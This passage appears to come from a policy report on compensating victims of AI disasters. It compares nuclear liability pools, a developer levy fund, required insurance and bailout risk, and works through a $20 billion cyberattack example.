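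European nuclear law already combines several sources of money. According to Tran, private insurance provides at least €700 million under the Paris Convention, the government at least €500 million and other member countries at least €300 million. Tran doubts this arrangement would transfer easily to AI. Nuclear law makes the plant's operator responsible, while an AI product may involve many companies, some of them too small to pay. Making only frontier developers liable, as the Future of Life Institute proposes, would avoid some of this difficulty.

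Suppose a cyberattack costs $20 billion and the developer responsible has $5 billion in assets and $2 billion in insurance. A fund that collected $680 million a year would have $3.4 billion after five years. Together these sources would provide $10.4 billion, leaving $9.6 billion unpaid. Congress could bill the other developers for the rest, as Friedman proposes, or the loss could fall on victims and taxpayers.

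Developers may expect taxpayers to rescue them. Trout argues that a government cannot convincingly promise to let an industry fail if the economy or national security depends on it, and thinks AI is becoming such an industry. Deepwater Horizon is somewhat reassuring because Trout found little sign of a rescue, although the companies did rely on government emergency services. An AI disaster might also make the public too angry to support a rescue.

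Tran warns that government-backed compensation could leave the public with the losses while developers keep the profits. A levy would reduce the public's share, but a small fund could give developers an excuse to say they had already paid. In the cyberattack example, the levy would have raised $3.4 billion, and taxpayers could still face a bill of $9.6 billion. Doubling the levy would reduce that bill to $6.2 billion. Requiring the developer to carry another $3.4 billion of insurance would reduce it by the same amount. Unlike the levy, the insurance would provide the full sum even if the attack came in the first year.
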